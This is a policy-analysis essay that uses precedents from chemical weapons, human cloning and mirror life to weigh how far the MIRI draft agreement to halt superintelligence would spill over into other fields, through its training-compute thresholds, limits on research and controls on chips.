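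The Chemical Weapons Convention's central definition is the general-purpose criterion. All toxic chemicals and their precursors count as chemical weapons unless they are meant for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", in the wording quoted by the European research project ASSET. This condition makes intent easier to check, since a water company could justify keeping chlorine in tanks but would struggle to justify keeping it in artillery shells.

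The criterion covers unlisted substances. Chlorine is on none of the convention's lists, but using it as a weapon is plainly illegal. International investigators concluded that the Syrian air force did so in Douma in 2018. Novichok nerve agents were already illegal as weapons before the member states added them to the lists in 2019, the year after the attack on Sergei Skripal in Salisbury.

The lists, or schedules, mainly tell inspectors where to look:

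- Schedule 1 contains chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons and that have, in the words of WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), "little or no peaceful purpose", such as sarin. A country may hold at most one tonne in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmacy or protection.
- Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large quantities, including thiodiglycol. Plants must declare themselves if they make, process or consume more than a threshold amount in a year, which is one tonne for most of these chemicals and as little as a kilogram for the most worrying one.
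- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes on a large scale, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War and now an ingredient of plastics. Plants declare themselves if they make more than 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit those that make more than 200.

Plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals must also be declared. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit civilian plants mainly to check that the declarations are true and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals. A member state can also request a challenge inspection of any site it suspects. According to *Information About the Convention*, published by NACWC, India's authority for the convention, a state may ask to convert a former weapons factory to peaceful production instead of destroying it.

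The scheme still has some spillover. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, is on Schedule 1, and laboratories need tiny amounts of it to test whether seafood is safe. The original rules delayed this kind of useful work by requiring 30 days' notice before anyone sent a Schedule 1 chemical abroad. In 1999 the member states dropped the waiting period for medical and diagnostic shipments of up to five milligrams. A small amendment could fix the problem because everyone could agree on which work was useful.

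The convention also has a disputed exception that allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The member states took until 2021 to decide that spraying such drugs on people is inconsistent with law enforcement, and Russia opposed the decision.

The Chemical Weapons Convention works as well as it does partly because chemists can identify sarin in a sample and know beforehand what it does. Quantity is also a good clue to purpose, since armies need tonnes of an agent and laboratories need only grams. A ban on dangerous AI could use quantity in the same way for as long as dangerous training needs thousands of chips, but regulators would have no comparable way to identify a dangerous system and know beforehand what it does. Quantity is a much weaker clue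 in biology, where a single vial of pathogen can grow into any amount. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar purpose test but no schedules listing specific agents.

### Human cloning at the United Nations

Negotiators can also fail because they want to ban different things. In 2001, France and Germany asked the United Nations to draw up a treaty against creating a baby that is a genetic copy of another person, known as reproductive cloning. Hardly any government defended reproductive cloning. But scientists can also clone human embryos for research, usually to obtain stem cells, and destroy them within days. Supporters called this therapeutic cloning and hoped it would lead to treatments.

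Costa Rica, the United States and many other countries wanted the treaty to forbid both reproductive and research cloning. Some of them objected to research cloning itself because they considered it wrong to create a human embryo in order to destroy it. The United States also argued that a ban on reproductive cloning alone would be unenforceable, because once laboratories could legally make cloned embryos, officials would find it hard to stop someone from implanting one. This is the inseparability claim applied to one medical procedure. Belgium, the United Kingdom and others wanted the treaty to ban only reproductive cloning and let each country decide whether to allow research cloning.

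In November 2003, supporters of the wider ban were close to a narrow majority. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, they expected more countries to join them once serious negotiations began, and they wanted to act before scientists started research cloning. Iran, on behalf of the Islamic countries, moved to postpone the matter for two years, and the motion passed by 80 votes to 79. The General Assembly later shortened the delay to one year, but in November 2004 the UN gave up on a treaty and settled for a non-binding declaration, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*.

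The United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning asks governments to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. A government that permits research cloning can therefore argue that its research is compatible with both. Even with this qualification, the General Assembly adopted the declaration by only 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, in March 2005. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, the British representative said that the reference to human life could amount to a call for a total ban, and that the Assembly had missed its chance to adopt a treaty.

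Insisting on a wider ban prevented a binding rule on the one practice that nearly everyone opposed. Supporters of the wider ban could reply that a narrow treaty would have made research cloning look respectable, which they considered worse than no treaty. Campaigners against superintelligence face a similar question about whether to insist on restricting research as well if some governments would accept only a ban on the finished system.

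### Mirror life

Biologists are now having a similar argument over mirror organisms, which do not exist. The proteins in living things consist almost entirely of "left-handed" amino acids, and their DNA is "right-handed". A mirror organism would reverse both. Immune systems, viruses and predatory microbes recognise their targets largely by shape, so a mirror bacterium might be able to infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

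In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror organisms. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that they thought the capability was at least a decade away. Several of the researchers had previously wanted to create such organisms. Few scientists now defend that goal, but scientists disagree about how much of the research leading up to it should stop.

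Mirror molecules are useful for the same reason that mirror bacteria might be dangerous. The body breaks them down slowly and its immune system reacts to them only mildly, so dozens are under development as drugs. Almost nobody wants to ban these drugs. The hard case is the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the structure that makes proteins in cells. It could produce mirror drugs in quantity, but it would also be an important component of a mirror cell.

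At the National Academies workshop in September 2025, the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that the mirror ribosome might be a red line. He was thinking of a mixture of purified molecules that makes proteins in a test tube. If a mirror version could copy itself, someone might enclose it in a membrane and have something close to a living cell. Another participant, Joel Schneider, thought significant technical hurdles might still remain between the ribosome and an organism.

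The molecular biologist Ting Zhu argued against early limits the same month, in a comment in *Nature*. Zhu (2025) says that people have confused mirror molecules with mirror organisms, which are far beyond present science. His group at Westlake University in China took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It has been working on a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and is still years from finishing. He expects that ribosome to make only short peptides and small proteins. Zhu has a stake in the outcome, since a ban on mirror ribosomes would end his project, but he also has a good idea from his own work of how hard they are to make.

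He proposes a later checkpoint, when someone assembles a self-replicating cell of ordinary handedness from its parts. Nobody has done this yet, and he thinks a mirror cell would be much harder, so governments could wait until then and still have time to write rules. Everyone could recognise when this checkpoint had been reached. Charo told the workshop that organisers of a 2015 summit on human gene editing had advised a halt until there was "societal consensus", without defining it, and so had in effect called for a prohibition. The 2025 statement on superintelligence has the same weakness because it sets a condition of broad scientific consensus.

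Zhu's checkpoint is safe only if there is no quicker route to a mirror cell. The 2024 warning also discussed converting an ordinary cell into a mirror cell step by step. Zhu replies that there is too little evidence that this would work, which is true, but one would expect little evidence for a method that nobody has seriously tried. His comparison with banning molecular cloning before it had produced insulin is also weak, because biologists did pause some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and insulin from engineered bacteria still reached patients in 1982.

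*No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an article in MIT Technology Review in April 2026, reported that Zhu and others still considered a broad moratorium on early research premature. In June the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall concluded that making mirror organisms fails their risk-benefit test. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *More tedium to call out*, criticised them for spending time on mirror molecules, which he said were "never an issue". He is right about most mirror-molecule drugs, but a mirror ribosome is an issue.

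According to the news site KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy in July to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life, and specialists discussed the subject again in Singapore on September 28. KZ24 also reports a proposal in The Economist that countries monitor orders for unusual biochemical components and refuse to fund mirror organisms. Monitoring orders would resemble the chemical schedules, since drug makers could keep buying the components while officials watched for suspicious purchases.

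Mint's spring opinion piece *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* claims that the scientists' voluntary moratorium has held. It credits a small community that agreed about the danger, pioneers willing to abandon their own work, and the absence of commercial investment or national rivalry. These reasons are plausible, but the halt has been easy to keep so far, because it has lasted less than two years and nobody expected a mirror organism for at least ten. It also applies only to organisms, so Zhu can keep building his ribosome without breaking it. Researchers who regard the ribosome as the red line would say the halt is already too narrow.

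## Limits on AI training and on AI research

The MIRI draft agreement limits the size of AI training runs. Better training methods would let developers build ever more capable systems within that limit, so the draft also restricts research into such methods. The research restrictions are much harder to keep narrow than the limit on training runs.

### The training thresholds

A developer can estimate the size of a training run before it starts. For most language models, it is about 6 × N × D FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs.

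Scher and colleagues propose different rules for runs of different sizes:

- Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs, the parties prohibit training.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, the developer must submit all the code and data beforehand and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The agreement's technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.
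- Below 10<sup>22</sup>, nobody needs permission.

A separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs applies to further training of models that exist when the agreement begins. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs. Developers have released many of them for anyone to download, so governments could not recall them but could still prevent large modifications. Ordinary adaptation would remain legal. A company that adapts a 70-billion-parameter model to its own documents, using 100 million tokens, needs about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs, less than 1/200 of the amount that requires approval.

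The draft's main limit is well below the size of leading models. The table's figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources used in AI.

| Model | Estimated training FLOPs | Multiple of the 10<sup>24</sup> limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 5 |
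| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 20 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 500 |

Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows what size of run would produce a dangerous system, and they want a margin in case methods improve. As a precedent, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The lower threshold is meant for hobbyists. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Even at full speed, such a group would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs and about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

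### How fast a training limit wears out

Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor *a* each year. A system that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs today will take 10<sup>24</sup> / *a*<sup>t</sup> after *t* years. It reaches 10<sup>22</sup> when *a*<sup>t</sup> = 100, which gives

*t* = ln(100) / ln(*a*).

After that, anyone could train the system without telling the authorities. If *a* is 3, as the draft assumes, reaching that point takes about 4.2 years.

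Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, derived that rate from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They compared how well the models predicted standard texts, such as Wikipedia articles, and fitted an equation that separates the effect of better methods from the effects of larger models and more data. The computation needed for a given accuracy halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, which later writers round up to 3. At 2.7, the fall to 10<sup>22</sup> takes about 4.7 years, with an interval of 2.5 to 7.9 years. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out gains from later training, including training to reason at length.

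Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a higher rate. They combined the results of 38 tests to give each of 179 models a single ability score, *C*, and assumed that *C* = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*, where *F* is the training computation, *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed to reach a given score fell each year by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6.

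Small changes in *k* make a large difference to the result. The Llama 2 family alone gives a yearly saving of a factor of 4, the Llama 3.1 family gives a factor of 20, and the full range of estimates is 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would mean that methods were not improving, so the limit would never lose its effect.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method, with models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on an index of ten tests, the author found the models that had reached that score with less computation than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. On the median line, the computation needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average of the lines gives a factor of about 60. After taking other studies into account, the author estimates a factor of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

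Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate the pace. According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the computation to train and did better on tests. The draft would have prohibited the older model but only required approval for the newer one.

The lines behind the MIRI estimate range from a saving of 2 times a year to almost 30,000. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone*, replied that such a wide range shows the method is unreliable. He also thought that developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. But he agreed that 3 is too low for the rate at which later developers catch up with an existing model. His own forecast for matching one DeepSeek model implied a saving of about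 13 times over a year.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a writer who worked on some of the earlier studies, reviews all these estimates and gives 10 as a best guess.

| Source | Yearly saving (*a*) | Uncertainty | Years from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 | 2.6 |
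| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 2 to 200 (80%), around a best guess of 20 | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | as above | 1.1 |

The evidence is too poor to choose one row with confidence. But nearly all of it suggests that a fixed limit would stop being effective within a few years, and the draft's halt could last for decades.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes smooth progress, but a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of about 7, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention could arrive with little warning.

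Other omissions suggest that progress might be slower under a ban. Developers often train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with about 3% of the training computation. Under the draft, developers could keep distilling existing large models but could not train better large ones to distill. The fastest rates in the table include gains from distillation, so those rates would probably fall.

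Some improvements also raise efficiency more on large training runs than on small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. If that pattern is common, a cap on the size of runs would also slow the algorithmic progress that makes the cap less effective. The experiments used tiny models, however, with runs of at most about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPs, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds near the draft's limits.

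Progress might also be faster than the formula implies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that if AI systems take over AI research, better software alone might make them extremely powerful very quickly, whatever the limits on hardware. The formula also counts only the computation used in training, but models that reason at length gain ability from the computation they use while answering too. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that experts disagree about whether thresholds should count that computation.

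The formula starts from a system that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs, and Scher and colleagues do not expect systems of that size to be dangerous with current methods. If a dangerous system would take 10<sup>27</sup> FLOPs today, the requirement would fall to 10<sup>22</sup> in about ten and a half years at *a* = 3 and in five years at *a* = 10.

Governments could try to keep up by lowering the thresholds every year, as the draft allows. But at *a* = 3, the largest group of chips anyone could own without monitoring would have to shrink within two and a half years from 16 H100s to one. The thresholds would eventually cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor those computers, and perhaps impossible. They would rather restrict the relatively few people who can improve AI methods than everyone who owns a computer.

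This argument is strong unless the halt is short. Over two years at *a* = 3, better methods reduce the computing power needed for training by only a factor of nine, and governments could allow for that by starting with a lower limit. But at *a* = 10 they reduce it by a factor of 100, so even a two-year halt would be hard to maintain without research rules.

### The research that Article VIII restricts

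Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This includes research on better AI chips, on ways to spread training across many small sites to escape monitoring, and on training improvements that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or drastically reduce the computation they need. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, remains legal as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities.

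An international office, the Research Controls division, sorts restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Scientists may continue controlled research if their government monitors it and the division can review it. Nobody may carry out prohibited research, and the parties may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it either. Scher and colleagues list all these activities so that nobody can escape the ban by splitting a project between countries. The article does not explain how to tell a controlled project from a prohibited one, so researchers would have to ask the division.

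Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs may use only techniques on an approved list. Such a list excludes methods that nobody has thought of yet, which a list of forbidden techniques can't do, but it also excludes harmless new methods until somebody approves them. It also helps inspectors, because an unfamiliar technique in a declared run would be evidence of forbidden research.

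The research rules, unlike the training rules, have no minimum size. The largest model in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, took about 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs to train. That is less than 1/400 of the draft's threshold for approval, yet the transformer is the kind of discovery the draft aims to prevent. An exemption for small experiments would defeat the purpose of Article VIII, but without one the article applies to students as well as large companies.

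Vaswani and his colleagues were also working on a specific application, translation. A reviewer in 2017 could easily have approved their project as harmless. A reviewer who wanted to be sure of blocking the next transformer would have had to block a lot of other translation research too.

### How much damage outside AI?

Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, but they can still consistently hope for negligible damage outside AI because the definition does not forbid anything by itself. A spellchecker might meet the definition, but nobody trains one with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs and improving one would not bring superintelligence closer, so the limits on training and research would not affect it.

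The broad definition would matter more to people who run large computations for other purposes. If a European weather service trained a forecasting model with more than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs, it would have to show its code and data to international officials and wait for American and Chinese inspectors to approve the run. The technical body could grant weather models an exception, but the United States or China could veto it.

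Useful fields could also lose new methods. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and a better one might improve both a chatbot and a program that reads X-rays. If the Research Controls division prohibited the work because of the chatbot, the X-ray program would not improve either. The hope of sparing useful fields is therefore most plausible for those where existing AI methods are good enough.

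The draft also allows the restrictions to spread to other approaches to AI, including brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms, older AI based on explicit rules, and connectomics. Connectomics is the branch of neuroscience that maps the connections between nerve cells. Many of its researchers want to understand the brain and have no interest in building AI, so the damage from restricting it would be hard to call negligible. There is a good reason to keep the option open, since another approach might need so little computation that the training limits would not stop it. But the authors cannot know in advance whether they will need it.

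The technical body's director can also change the definition of restricted research immediately when delay would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it. This emergency power is useful after an alarming discovery, but it could make universities reluctant to start legal projects that nearly meet the definition.

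### Free speech and the born-secret rule

In the United States, a ban on publishing and teaching AI methods would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects speech from the government. American courts are especially suspicious of orders that forbid publication in advance. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. It made secret by default any data on atomic weapons, on producing fissionable material, or on using that material for power. This rule is called "born secret" because it covers information from the moment somebody thinks of it, even somebody who has never worked for the government.

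The rule had a spillover: it covered civilian nuclear power as well as bombs. Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act in 1954, partly so that private companies could see some of the secret data and build a nuclear industry.

The best-known test of the rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, wrote an article for The Progressive, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no access to classified documents and worked out the design from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily barred the magazine from publishing it. Warren reasoned that the risk of contributing to a nuclear war outweighed the risk of wrongly violating the magazine's rights. A judge who believed that AI might kill everyone could reason the same way.

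In September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by the computer programmer Charles Hansen that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and The Progressive published the article. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

Supporters of Article VIII can take some encouragement from the case, since a court did stop publication for about six months. But the order became pointless once another amateur published similar information, and this would happen more easily with AI. University and company researchers have published AI methods for decades, whereas nuclear weapons design began in guarded government laboratories. Many people could also try a new training method on computers they already own, while someone who learns how a hydrogen bomb works still needs plutonium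 or enriched uranium to build one.

Putting the ban in a treaty would not remove the constitutional problem. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), four Supreme Court justices wrote that no treaty can free the government from constitutional limits. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin by restricting the funding and publication of research. Funding is safer to start with, because a government can decline to pay for research without forbidding anyone to talk about it.

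### Lighter proposals and the law now

Most other proposals for a halt are less demanding than the MIRI draft. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence is a single sentence, with no thresholds or rules on research. That made it easy for people who disagree about both to sign, but it also makes it impossible to work out how much harmless activity the statement would stop.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a more detailed plan in "Keep the Future Human" (2025). He wants to cap training at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOPs, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft, and to limit the speed of a running AI system to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs per second, roughly the output of 100,000 H100s. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and apply lighter rules to systems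 that lack one of the three. Today's products and most research could continue, but his caps, like any others, would become less effective over time. At *a* = 10, a system that takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOPs to train now would take 10<sup>24</sup> in three years.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also concentrates on computation. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would use licences, export controls and changes to the hardware to stop training runs above a critical size. The treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would let developers train models above a threshold under close supervision, and the supervisors could order a pause if the risks became unacceptable. This would cause less spillover than a ban, but it depends on supervisors recognising a dangerous system in time. Scher and his colleagues reject this approach because they think nobody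 can reliably recognise such a system in time.

Current law is much less strict than any of these plans. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs is presumed to carry systemic risk. Since August 2025, its developer has had to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A California law in force since January 2026 applies to developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs and requires the largest to publish safety plans. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

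Neither the European nor the Californian law prohibits a training run because of its size or restricts research into better training methods. Their thresholds also become less effective as those methods improve. If *a* = 10, a developer could match one of today's 10<sup>25</sup>-FLOP models next year with a tenth of the computation, and the European presumption of systemic risk would not apply to the new model.

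## How a ban reaches chip factories and ordinary computers

Under the MIRI draft agreement, inspectors would start tracking AI chips in the factory, and some of the same factories make processors for phones and laptops. The harm to ordinary computing would depend largely on whether governments monitor those production lines, limit their output or shut them down.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

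Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips and pays other companies to make them. A chip factory, or fab, builds the circuits on a disc of silicon one layer at a time. It prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that do this. The result is a logic chip, the processor that does the arithmetic. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC accounted for around 90% of the most advanced logic chips in 2025. They think only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips.

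The processor needs memory that can keep up with it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. A packaging plant then joins processor and memory, server makers build the packages into racks, and data-centre operators install the racks. An outline of the supply chain by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also includes energy and network providers. Those companies serve everybody, so a ban could hardly target AI through them.

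The earlier steps are better chokepoints, meaning scarce inputs from so few suppliers that governments can control a technology through them.

| Input | Main suppliers | What else depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (all of them) | New phone and laptop processors, much new memory |
| Advanced logic chips | TSMC (about 90% in 2025) | New phone and laptop processors |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Supercomputers; the same firms make most ordinary memory |
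| AI chip designs | Nvidia (the vast majority) | Nvidia also designs graphics cards for games |

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, treats the world's dependence on TSMC as a strategic risk, but that dependence would make a ban easier to enforce. Rivals also cannot appear quickly. CNAS, another think tank, reports in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build, even though AI companies badly want more chips. The main exception is China, which has its own emerging supply chain and already makes some notable AI chips.

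### What the draft asks of chipmakers

Under Article VI of the draft, inspectors would track every new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared facility. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips until they could. The agreement's Executive Council may also cap annual production. The cap would allow modest growth and the replacement of old chips, but would prevent a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement.

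Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but selling chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the whole council, because a chip lasts only a few years while a factory can produce chips for many years. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor equipment.

Article VI also covers chips that have nothing to do with AI. Members would need approval to sell a non-member any chip made with 28-nanometre or newer manufacturing technology (smaller numbers are newer), and the technical body would track the sale. Factories began making 28-nanometre chips in volume in 2011, so the rule would cover the main processors of nearly all smartphones and laptops now on sale. Members could trade these chips freely among themselves.

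The research restrictions in Article VIII also cover designing faster or more efficient AI chips and advances in fabricating "AI-relevant chips or chip components". Scher and colleagues reason that a data centre with more efficient chips would use less electricity and be easier to hide. They also worry that someone might find a way to make AI chips outside the few plants that inspectors can watch.

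### The sixteen-chip rule

Article V would require any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a facility that its government has declared. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger centre and use them remotely. Governments would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip, and then wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

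Article VII lets inspectors install cameras inside the facilities, measure power use and rerun samples of the owners' work to check what the chips are doing. If the inspectors cannot rule out forbidden training, the owner must switch the chips off.

The number 16 comes from the training thresholds. An H100 performs at most about 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at 8-bit precision, a coarse number format that some developers use for training. Scher and colleagues assume that a real training run achieves half of this, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then perform

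16 × 0.5 × 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> ≈ 1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPs a second.

At that speed, 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs take about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The prohibited level of 10<sup>24</sup> takes a hundred times as long, or two years. An H100 is half as fast at 16-bit precision, so both times would double. Larger clusters reach the thresholds much sooner:

| H100s | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs |
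|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

Scher and colleagues think inspectors could find a cluster of 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. The limit of 16 chips is therefore already too low to enforce with confidence.

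### Who owns that many chips?

Many research universities have computing clusters above the limit. In 2024, Princeton announced a cluster of 300 H100s, and the University of Texas at Austin announced one of 600. On the same assumptions, Princeton's cluster could reach the prohibited level in 39 days and Texas's in under three weeks, so exempting universities would leave a large gap in the rule. If each of the 187 American universities in the top research category had one cluster above the limit, the rule would cover nearly 200 sites on American campuses alone. This is a guess, since some may have none and others several.

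The rule would cover AI developers and cloud providers, and also any bank, carmaker or drug company with a few racks of its own AI chips. Read literally, it might even cover an internet café, because the draft counts graphics processors as AI chips and adds up chips in the same place even if they aren't connected. By the draft's measure, Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a third of the computing power of an H100. Forty-eight of them, which a games studio could easily have on its employees' desks, exceed the limit. At their launch price they cost about $77,000, compared with about $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025.

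Scher and colleagues plainly don't intend to inspect internet cafés, and they leave the precise definition of AI chips to an annex. They could count only chips with fast connections between them, but then somebody could keep a thousand unconnected chips in a warehouse and add the cables later.

Very few hobbyists own 16 H100s or 48 gaming cards, but some might still exceed the draft's separate memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total in 16 H100s. In 2025 Apple sold the Mac Studio, a desktop computer with up to 512 gigabytes of memory shared between its processor and graphics. Three with the maximum memory have 1,536 gigabytes in total and cost under $30,000. The annex would also need to specify whether shared memory counts toward the limit.

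### How small is the spillover?

Scher and colleagues expect that monitoring chip production would have "relatively small spillover effects". AI chips may be made on the same production lines as smartphone chips, but inspectors can recognise them by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers AI models run on. This is convincing, at least for monitoring, because an inspector who counts AI chips has no reason to delay a shipment of phone processors.

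It is less convincing for the draft's controls on chip use. The draft lists "every supercomputer" among the clusters it covers. One of its methods for preventing training is to slow the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Weather and physics simulations also need fast connections, so this method would damage them too. The draft also allows inspectors to restrict low-precision arithmetic instead, which would spare many simulations because they typically use 64-bit numbers.

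The research rules would probably do more harm to ordinary computing than anything else in the chip articles. Phone processors and AI chips rely on the same advances in fabrication, and phones often get them first. Apple put a 3-nanometre processor in an iPhone in 2023, while Nvidia's leading AI chips still used versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process. A ban on better fabrication would therefore hold back phones and laptops even if existing factories kept running as before. The technical body could class such research as controlled and let it continue under supervision, but a process that makes better phone chips could also make better AI chips.

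The effect of the 28-nanometre rule depends on which countries stay out of the coalition. If a large country refused to join, its phone makers would need the coalition's permission to buy processors from any member. Scher and colleagues want access to chips to be a reason for joining, so some of this harm would be deliberate pressure, even though it would raise phone prices for people who have nothing to do with AI.

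Some spillover could be beneficial. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which AI chips use, takes up factory capacity that could make ordinary memory, and the price of ordinary memory rose steeply from late 2025 as manufacturers favoured AI customers. If a ban reduced demand for AI chips, home computers might well cost less.

### The gaming card in the export controls

American export controls show what happens when a government defines AI chips by a formula. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for selling chips to China if they were both powerful and able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly as powerful as its best chips but had slower connections. In October 2023 the government dropped the connection test and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP):

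TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits.

A chip that works at several precisions gets the highest of its scores. The H100 does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. The new rule restricted chips that scored 4,800 or more. It exempted weaker chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres, including most gaming cards. But the RTX 4090 does about 330.3 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores 5,285, about 10% over the limit. The 2022 rule had not restricted it because its connections were slow.

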